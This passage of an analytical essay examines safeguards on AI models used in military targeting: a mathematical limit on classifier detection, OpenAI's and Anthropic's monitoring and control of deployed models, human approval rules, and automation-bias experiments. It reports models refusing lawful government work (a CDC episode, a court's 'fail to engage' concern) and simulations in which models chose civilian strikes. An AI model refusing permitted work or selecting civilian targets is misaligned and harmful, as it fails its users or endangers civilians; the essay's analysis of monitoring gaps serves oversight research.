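The first premise is well supported for autonomous weapons, since the same list can lead to an attack with or without human review. The second is true almost by definition. The third holds for the way people usually set these systems up, but they could change that by having other software supply the missing facts. Whether the fourth holds depends on the safeguard. Anthropic's own results suggest that a good classifier is hard to bypass for weapons instructions, but those results come from a case where the first premise is false.

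The 20% figure is a judgement, which Amodei introduced as Anthropic's "general sense". It is unclear whether he meant 20% of forbidden requests, of the harm prevented or of something else. He also had reasons to be harsh, since he was writing about a rival on the day the government cut off his company.

His argument also applies to Claude. If a model cannot detect whether an officer will review a list, Anthropic can require that review only by contract, and Anthropic cannot see whether the customer complies.

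On 5 March, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, apologised for the memo's tone and wrote that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, reports that even people who broadly sympathised with Anthropic in the dispute had criticised the memo. The blogger thezvi, who is firmly on Anthropic's side, reproduces the apology in full in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*. He called some of the memo ill-considered but most of it a correct technical explanation. Amodei did not specifically withdraw the technical argument, and its premises can be checked without relying on him. The percentage is based only on his opinion, and he has since distanced himself from the memo that contained it.

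In the memo, Amodei also dismissed a classifier that Palantir had offered to both Anthropic and OpenAI, supposedly to block certain applications. He wrote that Palantir had assumed the companies' real problem was unhappy employees who needed placating. This criticizes Palantir's motives but does not show that the classifier would have failed. As the company behind Maven, Palantir could in principle have given a classifier information that a model supplier lacks, such as whether a user exported a list or opened each entry. It is not publicly known whether its proposal would have used any of that information. The Decoder reports, citing a person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans, that OpenAI is not working with Palantir on its Pentagon business.

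### A ceiling on detection

Amodei's first three premises can be turned into a mathematical limit. Let the distribution P describe how often each possible text occurs among permitted requests, and let F do the same for forbidden requests. A "text" means everything the classifier receives. A classifier in effect defines a set of texts to flag. Its true-positive rate is the probability that a forbidden request falls in that set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that a permitted one does.

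The total variation distance between P and F, written TV(P, F), is the largest gap between those two probabilities that any set of texts can produce. It is 0 if the two kinds of request look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. The limit follows directly from this definition:

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, F)

The limit applies to trained refusals and to every classifier that works from the same text. A more capable model can get closer to the limit but cannot exceed it.

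Suppose a military office sends 10,000 requests, of which 100 (1%) are forbidden and 9,900 are permitted. Suppose also that the distance is 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration and not measured from military traffic. The distance would be 0.1 if, for instance, a particular format appeared in 15% of forbidden requests and 5% of permitted ones, and the requests were otherwise indistinguishable.

If the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, the classifier raises 495 false alarms. Its true-positive rate can be at most 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, so it catches at most 15 of the 100 forbidden requests. Even if it catches all 15, only one in 34 of its 510 flags is a real case.

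Changing the threshold does not help much. With the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's weapons classifier, the classifier would raise only about 5 false alarms, but it could catch at most about 10 forbidden requests. Catching half of all the forbidden requests would require a false-positive rate of at least 40%, or 3,960 false alarms.

The distance is zero when the careful officer and the score-threshold program both send the 200 records with the same instruction and nothing else. The true-positive rate then cannot exceed the false-positive rate, so the operator can do no better than picking requests at random.

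### What extra context changes

The ceiling rises if the classifier receives information that separates the two groups better. Suppose the planning software attaches a record to each request, showing whether a person must approve every object before the software passes it on. Approval is recorded as required for 98% of the permitted requests and for 10% of the forbidden ones, perhaps because someone later switches the approval step off. A classifier that flags every request whose record doesn't show that approval is required would catch 90 of the 100 forbidden requests and raise 198 false alarms.

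This works only if the source of the record can be trusted. If users can fill in the field themselves and everyone enters "approval required", the distance drops back to 0.1 and a classifier that relied on the field alone would catch nothing.

| What the classifier receives | False-positive rate | Forbidden requests caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.05% | About 10 at most | About 5 |
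| Text only | 5% | 15 at most | 495 |
| Text only | 40% | 50 at most | 3,960 |
| Text and a reliable approval record | 2% | 90 | 198 |
| Text and a record that every user sets to "approval required" | 5% | 15 at most | 495 |

The approval software could produce the record automatically and sign it so users could not alter it. The AI company would still have to trust the armed force that runs the software. Software that can reliably determine whether a person has approved object 117 could also serve as an interlock itself, and the classifier would then be only a second check.

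An account's history also provides context. Suppose an account sends ten requests that are either all permitted or all forbidden, but otherwise independent. A classifier that reads all ten together has a higher ceiling, because the distance can rise from 0.1 to as much as 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Real accounts can mix permitted and forbidden requests. For example, a planning cell might use one account both for work that an officer reviews in the morning and for work that nobody reviews at night.

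The assumed distance of 0.1 may also be too pessimistic for models that act as agents. If the model can call a function that assigns aircraft, its instructions normally include a description of that function, which a classifier can flag. But if separate software takes the finished list and assigns the aircraft, the request may not mention the assignment at all. A classifier therefore has more evidence when the model does more of the work itself.

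### OpenAI's case for layers

OpenAI had publicly argued the opposite on 28 February, before the memo leaked. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It wrote that other AI labs had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI said it would keep full control of its "safety stack", the technical safeguards it runs around its models. It would run and update its own classifiers and would not supply "guardrails off" models.

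Court findings partly support this description of Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that has only some of these protections. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The court found that the usage policy for the Pentagon was a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce technologically.

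OpenAI's comparison is therefore reasonable, though limited. A usage policy cannot block a request, and even a classifier that catches 15 of 100 forbidden requests catches more than a monitor that can't intervene and whose scores the company never sees.

OpenAI wrote that its arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, and that it was confident its models could not end up powering autonomous weapons. A classifier that reads requests and answers cannot verify that an officer studied a list. Besides classifiers, OpenAI relied on the lack of edge deployment, the contract and existing law.

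How much each layer adds depends on whether it brings new information. A trained refusal, an input classifier and an output classifier that all work from the same request amount to a single, more elaborate classifier, with the same limit on what it can detect. The output classifier also sees the model's answer, but the answer adds nothing about the user's purpose because the model wrote it from the request. The engineers OpenAI planned to place alongside government staff are a more promising layer because they could look at the planning software or ask the officer what happens to the list, though they may not have the access or authority to do so.

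The technical details were also unsettled when OpenAI made these claims. On 4 March Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that the parties had three months to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms.

### What refusals cost

A mistaken refusal delays most users by a few minutes, but in dynamic targeting, staff may have only minutes for the whole process. A tool that sometimes refuses lawful work is also hard to plan around. These problems are the best argument armed forces have against refusals, and they apply even if the forces never intend to do anything the AI company would forbid.

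Refusals of government work played a part in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's September decision upholding the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to built-in restrictions that had stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. The judges considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

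The district court in California described a 2025 episode in which the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and the court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent. The CDC has to write about dangerous pathogens, and safeguards against biological weapons screen for that subject, so the refusals may have been ordinary false positives. The episode shows that refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, but it involved neither Claude Gov nor the Pentagon.

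Claude Gov avoids much of this problem by giving up some protection. By January 2026, its usage policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and its monitor could not interrupt any of that work. Anthropic told the court that, outside the negotiations over usage restrictions, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. The government did not dispute this account.

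The Pentagon also wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI. The Intercept obtained a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, through a freedom of information lawsuit. Its deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both parties signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

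OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in the final contract. OpenAI said it had never agreed to such language, that the document looked like an earlier draft from the Pentagon, and that the department had removed the phrase when OpenAI objected. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company.

The government's conflicting statements leave it unclear whether the document is the final contract. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said it was not the final version. Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI provided the full contract. An update signed on 27 February has the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted all the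 text under it. The Intercept has a conflict of interest because it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

In its denial, OpenAI attributes the wording to the Pentagon, so the Pentagon almost certainly asked for it. It is still unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it.

The practical meaning of "minimal refusal rates" is also unclear. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks it probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean that the model refuses few lawful military tasks, with classifiers still running outside the model. But the distinction matters little where permitted and forbidden requests look alike. In the earlier example, a safeguard that never stopped a permitted request could catch at most 10 of the 100 forbidden ones.

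### Two benchmarks

Researchers have started to measure how often models refuse military questions and what they choose when they do not refuse. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions. They took the rules from US documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, had Claude, GPT and Gemini models draft the questions, and checked the drafts by hand. In one question, a strike will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the strike may go ahead only if the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions.

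Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Six models refused at least one question, with refusal rates from 0.4% (two questions) for LLaMA 4 17B to 1.7% (nine questions) for Qwen 3 Next 80B. There were 33 refusals in almost 10,900 answers. Some seem to have occurred because terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered filters against violence, even when the question was about following the rules.

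These low rates do not show that a model would agree to rank 200 objects for attack. The researchers removed violent content from the questions so that it would not set off safety filters, and they asked models to choose the right rule from three options, not to help with a strike. They also counted any reply that did not match one of the three options as a refusal, so some of the 33 may have been formatting errors. Johns and colleagues treat every refusal as a mistake because each question has a lawful answer. Their benchmark therefore measures a kind of false-positive rate, not how many forbidden requests a model would decline.

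Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises to see what models do when they can choose strikes, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each crisis, one model played six nations for 14 turns, and each nation could take up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

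All three models chose civilian targets in some simulations, Gemini 2.5 in 16.7% of them, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA 3.1 in 66.7%. Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, out of as many as 252 actions. Dual-use strikes were far more common, at about 15 to 17 per simulation. Estimated civilian deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

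Drinkall argues that testing whether models refuse openly illegal orders may not be enough, because many real decisions are not clearly legal or illegal. For example, bombing a dual-use site such as a railway station can be lawful or unlawful depending on its military use and the number of people inside. A model trained to refuse obvious war crimes might plan the attack without objecting.

The simulations have serious limits, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. The casualty figures are rough averages from past attacks. The simulations had no human comparison group, so nobody knows whether officers given the same menu would have done better.

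Both studies tested GPT-4o. It tied for the best score on the rules of war and refused none of the questions, yet it chose at least one civilian target in about a third of its simulations. The harm was visible in the text because the menu openly named those targets, but the model's training still did not reliably prevent it. These rates may not apply to what the Pentagon uses now, because OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models and neither study included Claude Gov or the models OpenAI supplies for classified work.

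## Cloud-only deployment and monitoring by the company

OpenAI defended its Pentagon agreement partly by citing cloud-only deployment and monitoring by the company. Its post of 28 February set three red lines, under which the military would not use its models for mass surveillance inside the United States, to direct autonomous weapons, or to automate high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scoring. To protect these red lines, OpenAI would serve its models only from the cloud, and would run and update the safety stack there itself. Engineers with security clearances would help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop", though OpenAI did not claim that they would approve individual requests or strikes.

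Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued on LinkedIn that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway" (quoted in Glover, 2026, *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*). She also wrote that the Pentagon had not asked OpenAI to change how its models behave, and had objected only to usage policies that governed its operations. This claim is hard to reconcile with the request for "minimal refusal rates" in the document that The Intercept obtained, though she may have been describing only the final round of talks.

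### The argument from edge deployment

OpenAI claims that its cloud deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". A weapon does have to do its own computing when jamming or terrain cuts the radio link, or when there is too little time to wait for a reply, so a model on a remote server cannot steer it at those moments. But it does not follow that the model cannot make the weapon autonomous, because it can choose the target long before another computer steers the weapon towards it.

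OpenAI's argument for cloud-only deployment holds in the case of terminal guidance. Suppose a missile flies at 250 metres per second and needs a course correction every 20 milliseconds. If a cloud model takes one second to receive an image and return a correction, the missile will have travelled 250 metres and needed 50 corrections in that time. Even an accurate answer would be useless by then, and jamming near the target might stop it from arriving at all. Here the cloud-only rule is an engineered safeguard, because it prevents this use without relying on a classifier to recognise it or on the customer to keep a promise.

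The list of 200 objects is different because the drone can use it without a live link to the model. In the score-threshold arrangement, the cloud model ranks the objects, and planning software accepts any entry above 0.8 and sends its coordinates to an armed drone. The coordinates of object 117 fit into a few dozen bytes. The drone can receive them before take-off and reach the object with ordinary navigation even if it loses its link on the way. No person has chosen object 117, even though OpenAI's model is not on the drone. Whether the arrangement is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 depends on whether the planning software counts as part of the weapon system, not on where the model's server is.

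A cloud model can do a task if the link is working at the time and the answer arrives while it is still useful. The durations below are illustrative.

| Task | How long an answer stays useful | When the link must work | Can a cloud model do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a missile in its final seconds | About 20 milliseconds | Throughout the approach | No |
| Finding tanks again after they scatter | Seconds to minutes | While the drones search | Sometimes, if nobody jams the link |
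| Choosing a mobile launcher to attack | Minutes to an hour | Once, before the drone leaves | Yes |
| Ranking fixed radar sites | Days | Once, at any time before the attack | Yes |

An unnamed source made a similar objection to The Verge, according to Glover. The source said that large algorithms in the cloud carry out much of an autonomous weapon's kill chain, including identification and tracking. The source added that mass surveillance involves so much data that it is virtually impossible outside the cloud. If so, the cloud-only rule does nothing to enforce the red line on mass surveillance. An anonymous remark is weak evidence about how existing weapons work, but the logical point does not depend on it. The D.C. Circuit also took the possibility seriously in Anthropic's case. Quoting the case record, it wrote that the military could deploy Claude so that it "independently identifies and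 classifies an object as a military target", decides that the criteria for an attack are met, and launches the strike. The judges were describing what the technology might do, and they did not suggest that Claude would have to be on board the weapon.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that the cloud-only rule excludes the weapons for which autonomy is most valuable. Armed forces want autonomous weapons largely for situations in which communications fail, and an enemy could stop a weapon that depended on a distant server by cutting the link. The excluded kind of weapon is already in use. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* cites an August 2026 report in the New York Times on fully autonomous drones, whose machine-learning software runs on Nvidia chips. OpenAI probably gives up little under the rule, however, since its largest models need far more computing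 power than a small drone can carry.

OpenAI's contract also suggests that the company did not rely on the physical argument alone. One published clause places restrictions on using its system to "independently direct autonomous weapons". If a cloud model could never do this, the clause would be unnecessary. OpenAI can answer that it wanted several layers of protection, which is sensible, but then its confidence has to rest on all of them, not on the location of the servers alone.

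The boundary between cloud and edge is uncertain. A warship might carry a rack of servers and use a model on them to direct its drones. The servers are remote from the drones, but the link is short and the ship needs no connection to the outside world. One engineer might call this a private cloud and another edge deployment. OpenAI did not define either term in its post.

A cloud model can also help to build an onboard one. Engineers could have it label 50,000 drone photographs and then use the labels to train a small program that recognises missile launchers. The small program would go into the munition, while OpenAI's model stayed in the cloud. Nothing public indicates that the Pentagon has done this with OpenAI's models. But according to The Intercept, the 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all list "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the companies would refine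 their models. The term also covers systems that are not weapons, such as unarmed vehicles.

### What a company would have to see

If the location of the servers cannot rule out autonomous targeting, OpenAI has to detect it. The company claimed that its architecture would let it independently verify that nobody crossed its red lines. For the 200-object list, OpenAI would have to connect the model's answer to what people and software did afterwards.

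| Record | What it could show about object 117 | OpenAI's access | Anthropic's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The data and instructions the model received | OpenAI runs classifiers; whether its staff can read prompts is not public | None |
| Output | That the model ranked the object first | Whether staff can read outputs is not public | No direct visibility |
| Calling application | Whether a person or the planning software sent the request | Not public | No direct visibility |
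| Approval record | Who approved the object, and when | Not public | No direct visibility |
| Strike record | Whether and when anyone attacked it | Not public | No direct visibility |

Suppose the planning software receives the list of 200 objects at 9:01. If the approval record shows that an officer approved all 200 in the same second at 9:05, nobody studied them one by one on that screen. If the strike record shows that a drone attacked object 117 at 9:03, the attack came before the approval. In both cases, a company that sees only prompts and outputs sees an ordinary list. The records also need a shared identifier. If an officer retypes the coordinates into another program, an auditor may be unable to connect the strike with the list.

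A company could check a random sample of lists instead of tracing every one. If 1% of all lists led to attacks without review, auditors who followed 300 random lists from prompt to strike would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If only one list in 1,000 led to such an attack, they would need about 3,000 lists for the same chance. These figures assume that the records are complete and that the Pentagon does not choose the sample.

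It is not publicly known whether OpenAI can do anything like this. The amendment to its contract dated 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before giving the document to The Intercept. The section might give OpenAI access to approval records, or it might cover only the government's supervision of its own staff.

Under the same amendment, OpenAI is to place the engineers within the military to help government employees install and use its system, and they may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. They could be close enough to see where the model's lists go, but their job as described is to help the customer, not to inspect it. An engineer who noticed a breach might also be unable to describe it to managers who lack the necessary clearance.

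Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, is sceptical for a related reason. She told The Verge that the agreement's vague wording would let the company's leaders avoid lying to employees if the Pentagon lawfully used a model without their knowledge. Her comment, which Glover relays, is about the wording and not the monitoring system, but her concern largely depends on the leaders being unable to see how the Pentagon uses their models.

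The Decoder reported in March that OpenAI and the Pentagon had three months to settle the technical safeguards and deployment scenarios. That period should have ended around June, but neither appears to have described the outcome publicly.

Even less is known about the other suppliers. Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified networks, but the government had not yet produced those contracts when The Intercept published its findings. The Google and xAI documents that The Intercept did receive contain no oversight section, though the missing contracts may have one. In a newsletter article about OpenAI's work with US Cyber Command, Poulson says one reason for the secrecy is that the Pentagon favours "other transaction agreements" for AI, including those it awarded to OpenAI and Anthropic. These agreements fall outside the ordinary procurement rules, and officials do not have to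 disclose them on the government's public spending website.

Contracts in 2025 gave all four companies one source of information by allowing the Pentagon to brief them on operational missions and share datasets for testing. Such briefings can help a company improve a model, but they cannot serve as independent verification because the Pentagon decides what goes into them.

### Who runs the servers

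Running a model in the cloud does not guarantee that the company that made it can monitor its use. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov through partner platforms and outside cloud providers, but Anthropic cannot view the prompts. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

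OpenAI had a similar problem in 2023, when its policies forbade military use of its models but the Pentagon could reach them through Azure OpenAI, a service Microsoft offered under its licence to the technology. TechRadar, citing accounts from several OpenAI employees, reports that Microsoft's service was not subject to the same policies. The models remained in the cloud, but Microsoft's rules governed access to them.

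OpenAI says that this time it runs the safety stack itself, which would be a real advance on Anthropic's position. But its post does not name the cloud provider or explain who holds the logs. OpenAI would learn more from its classifiers than Anthropic does from Claude Gov's monitor only if the results reach OpenAI staff who are allowed to act on them.

### Control over a delivered model

Control over a model's behaviour is separate from the ability to see how people use it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that it has no control over a model after delivery and that the model does not change on its own. Anthropic cannot patch Claude as a software company patches a program, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test the replacement before anyone approves it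 for operations. They use prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests.

These facts weigh against Emil Michael's warning, in a memo of 2 March, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. This was one of the government's main fears, but the district court found nothing in the government's record to explain how the company could do so.

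The D.C. Circuit was more concerned with the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that this training counts as "manipulating" the product under the relevant statute, even without a bad motive. On this view, Anthropic keeps its influence even after losing access to a delivered model, because it decides how to train every replacement.

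That influence is real but slow. If Anthropic trained a new refusal into the next version, the Pentagon could find it in testing, reject the new version and keep the old one, though it would then have an ageing model. Testing could also miss the refusal, because tests cover only a sample of possible requests and a refusal can depend on small differences in wording. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her description is fair, but it applies to OpenAI's models too. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model.

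OpenAI claims more continuing control than Anthropic has. If it can update a classifier on a running service, it can change what an officer receives without training a new model. This resembles the power that Michael feared Anthropic might have. National Law Review points out that, under the appeals court's reasoning, the government could also treat a developer's ability to push software updates as grounds for calling it a supply-chain risk.

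The Pentagon may trust OpenAI to update its safety stack without prior approval. Or it may have to approve each update first, as it does with new versions of Claude, in which case OpenAI's "full control" over the stack is narrower than it sounds. An approval requirement would make the service more predictable for commanders, but it would also let the Pentagon delay a classifier designed to catch the Pentagon's own breaches.

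### Open-weight models

A developer gives up all technical control when it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. An armed force can run the model on its own servers, retrain it to remove refusals and leave out the classifiers. The developer receives no logs and cannot recall the copies. It can attach a licence that forbids use in autonomous weapons, but it would learn of a breach only from a leak, an investigation or the user.

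Claude Gov is hosted in the cloud, but it resembles an open-weight model in that Anthropic cannot see the prompts or change the model after delivery. Anthropic does know who its customer is, and it can refuse to supply the next version. The developer of an open-weight model can also keep its next version private, but anyone who has the current one can keep using it.

For a military buyer, this independence is an advantage, because no supplier can change the model or withdraw it during a war. It also limits what OpenAI can achieve by refusing edge deployment. An armed force that wants a language model on board a drone can install a small open-weight model instead, and no company would be monitoring it.

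## Human approval as a safeguard

An armed force can require an officer to approve each strike whatever model it uses, even an open-weight one without refusals or classifiers. Approval also comes late in the targeting chain, when the officer may know things the model did not. Both the Pentagon and Palantir have answered concerns about AI targeting by saying a person remains in the loop, but that description fits both someone who studies photographs and someone who clicks through a queue.

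### What a reviewer needs

Suppose object 117 is the grain lorry mislabelled as a missile launcher, and an officer sees the entry on a screen with an "approve" button. To catch the mistake, she needs enough time to examine the entry and ask for whatever is missing. She also needs information from a different source than the nomination. The label, the score and the model's one-sentence explanation all depend on the same misreading of one image, so studying them longer would not expose the error. A newer photograph or a call to a unit that has watched the road would help.

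The human approver must be competent to judge what she sees. To review a suspected launcher, for example, she must know what launchers look like from above and how the software tends to fail. She also needs the authority to reject a target, so that it comes off the list and nobody restores it without new evidence. Rejecting a target must not count against her.

That last condition is the hardest for an outsider to check. If the approver rejects a real launcher and it fires that night, her superiors will know who rejected it, whereas if she mistakes a lorry for a launcher and approves it, the error may not come out for months, if ever. Approval can therefore become the safe choice for her even if nobody orders it, and a command that counts targets cleared per shift adds to the pressure.

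A reviewer needs expertise, time, authority and good evidence, and having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. An expert with half an hour and full authority, but only a seven-year-old photograph to go on, will probably approve a strike on a building that has since become a school. The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets no minimum for either time or evidence.

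### One target, a batch or a veto

When an officer approves each target separately, the approval record can show what she looked at in each entry and for how long.

With batch approval, the approver decides once for many targets. Suppose a batch has 50 entries, 5 of them wrong, and she inspects 10 at random. On average, her sample will contain one wrong entry. Even if she recognises every wrong entry she inspects, an average of four will go through unless she sends back the whole batch. Batch approval makes more sense when one check covers every entry, as when a single recent photograph shows 50 military aircraft parked on one airfield.

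Under a veto rule, a strike goes ahead unless the human reviewer stops it. This differs most from an approval rule when the reviewer is busy or absent. If 1,000 nominations arrive evenly over a day, one comes every 86 seconds. If the only reviewer leaves her screen for ten minutes, about seven nominations will wait for her under an approval rule, but will go ahead unreviewed under a veto rule with no waiting period. Strikes will also be delayed or go ahead unreviewed, depending on the rule, if nominations arrive faster than she can review them.

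Giving an operator a veto over targets, rather than requiring her to approve them, may also weaken her sense of responsibility. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research in which people attached less blame to harmful inaction than to harmful action, even when the outcomes were the same. Failing to veto a wrong target is inaction, unlike approving one. None of that research concerned airstrikes, so this is only a plausible worry.

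### A thousand nominations a day

A rule that a human must approve every target can be met with very different amounts of review. In an illustrative case, a system produces 1,000 nominations a day and ten reviewers are on duty at all times. They have 14.4 minutes for each nomination, with no allowance for breaks or handovers, and the command needs at least 30 people to cover the eight-hour shifts. If each review takes 20 seconds instead, one person can clear all 1,000 nominations in about 5 hours and 33 minutes.

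Suppose that 10% of 1,000 nominations are wrong and that reviewers catch 30% of the errors. They stop 30 of the 100 wrong nominations and approve the other 70. If they also approve every correct nomination, the approved list has 970 entries, and review has lowered the error rate only from 10% to about 7%.

Reviewers will also reject some valid targets. If they reject 5% of the 900 correct nominations, they lose 45 valid targets to stop 30 wrong ones. A commander who looks into the rejections will find that most were mistakes, which gives him a reason to press for fewer.

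A second reviewer helps only if they can notice something the first missed. With two checks for every nomination, each check gets 7.2 minutes. If the checks are independent and each still catches 30% of the errors that reach it, 49 wrong nominations pass instead of 70. If both reviewers consult the same faulty record, the second may catch no further errors, which would leave the number at 70.

The 10% error rate could be much too high or much too low. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), citing Defense Department data, puts Maven's rate of correct object identification at roughly 60%. But that figure is for recognising objects, and a nomination may pass through several people after that step before it is finished.

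### Experiments on following advice

The 30% catch rate is also an assumption, and experiments offer only limited help in replacing it with a measured rate. In the largest experiment discussed here, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from a few features whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

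In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, each participant completed five practice rounds with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation and could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and whether the advice was correct.

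Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. For AI advice, the probability of switching depended on what Horowitz and Kahn call AI background, a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If this pattern holds for officers, a short introduction to AI could make them more willing to follow its advice. The estimates for people with more AI background depend on few participants, though, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86.

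Switching an answer to match the advice is not the same as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. A participant who drops a wrong answer for correct advice has used the advice well. Many participants also had little reason to trust their own judgment, since the average participant got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right and guessing would have averaged 2.5.

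Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information for a correct answer. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of the AI trials, and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

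The result is encouraging for armed forces, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help explain it, though they say they cannot prove this. But it does not mean that a trained officer would catch 92% of wrong nominations, because the cadets gave their own answer before they saw any advice, and the picture in front of them was enough to show that the advice was wrong. The researchers also counted bias only when a cadet changed an answer, so a cadet who misidentified the aircraft and then received advice that matched the mistake would keep the answer and not be counted.

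The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had randomised the label and the adviser's accuracy separately, so the label had no connection with accuracy. Officers who use a supplier's product may have to rely on similar assurances, which may or may not be accurate.

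Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct advice, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. That would make it far more common than automation bias, but the figures are probably too high. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the easier rounds should have produced about 524 AI trials for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians. The paper's totals are close to these, at 516 and 1,592, so they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, although the paper describes a filter that keeps only trials in which the advice contradicted it. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

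Both experiments measured only errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice. Errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, also matter for targeting, but neither experiment could measure them.

### Testimony about Lavender

The figure of 20 seconds comes from testimony about Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described the system in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. According to Democracy Now!, he reported that Lavender's list included as many as 37,000 Palestinians. His account relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, according to SiliconANGLE's *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (2024).

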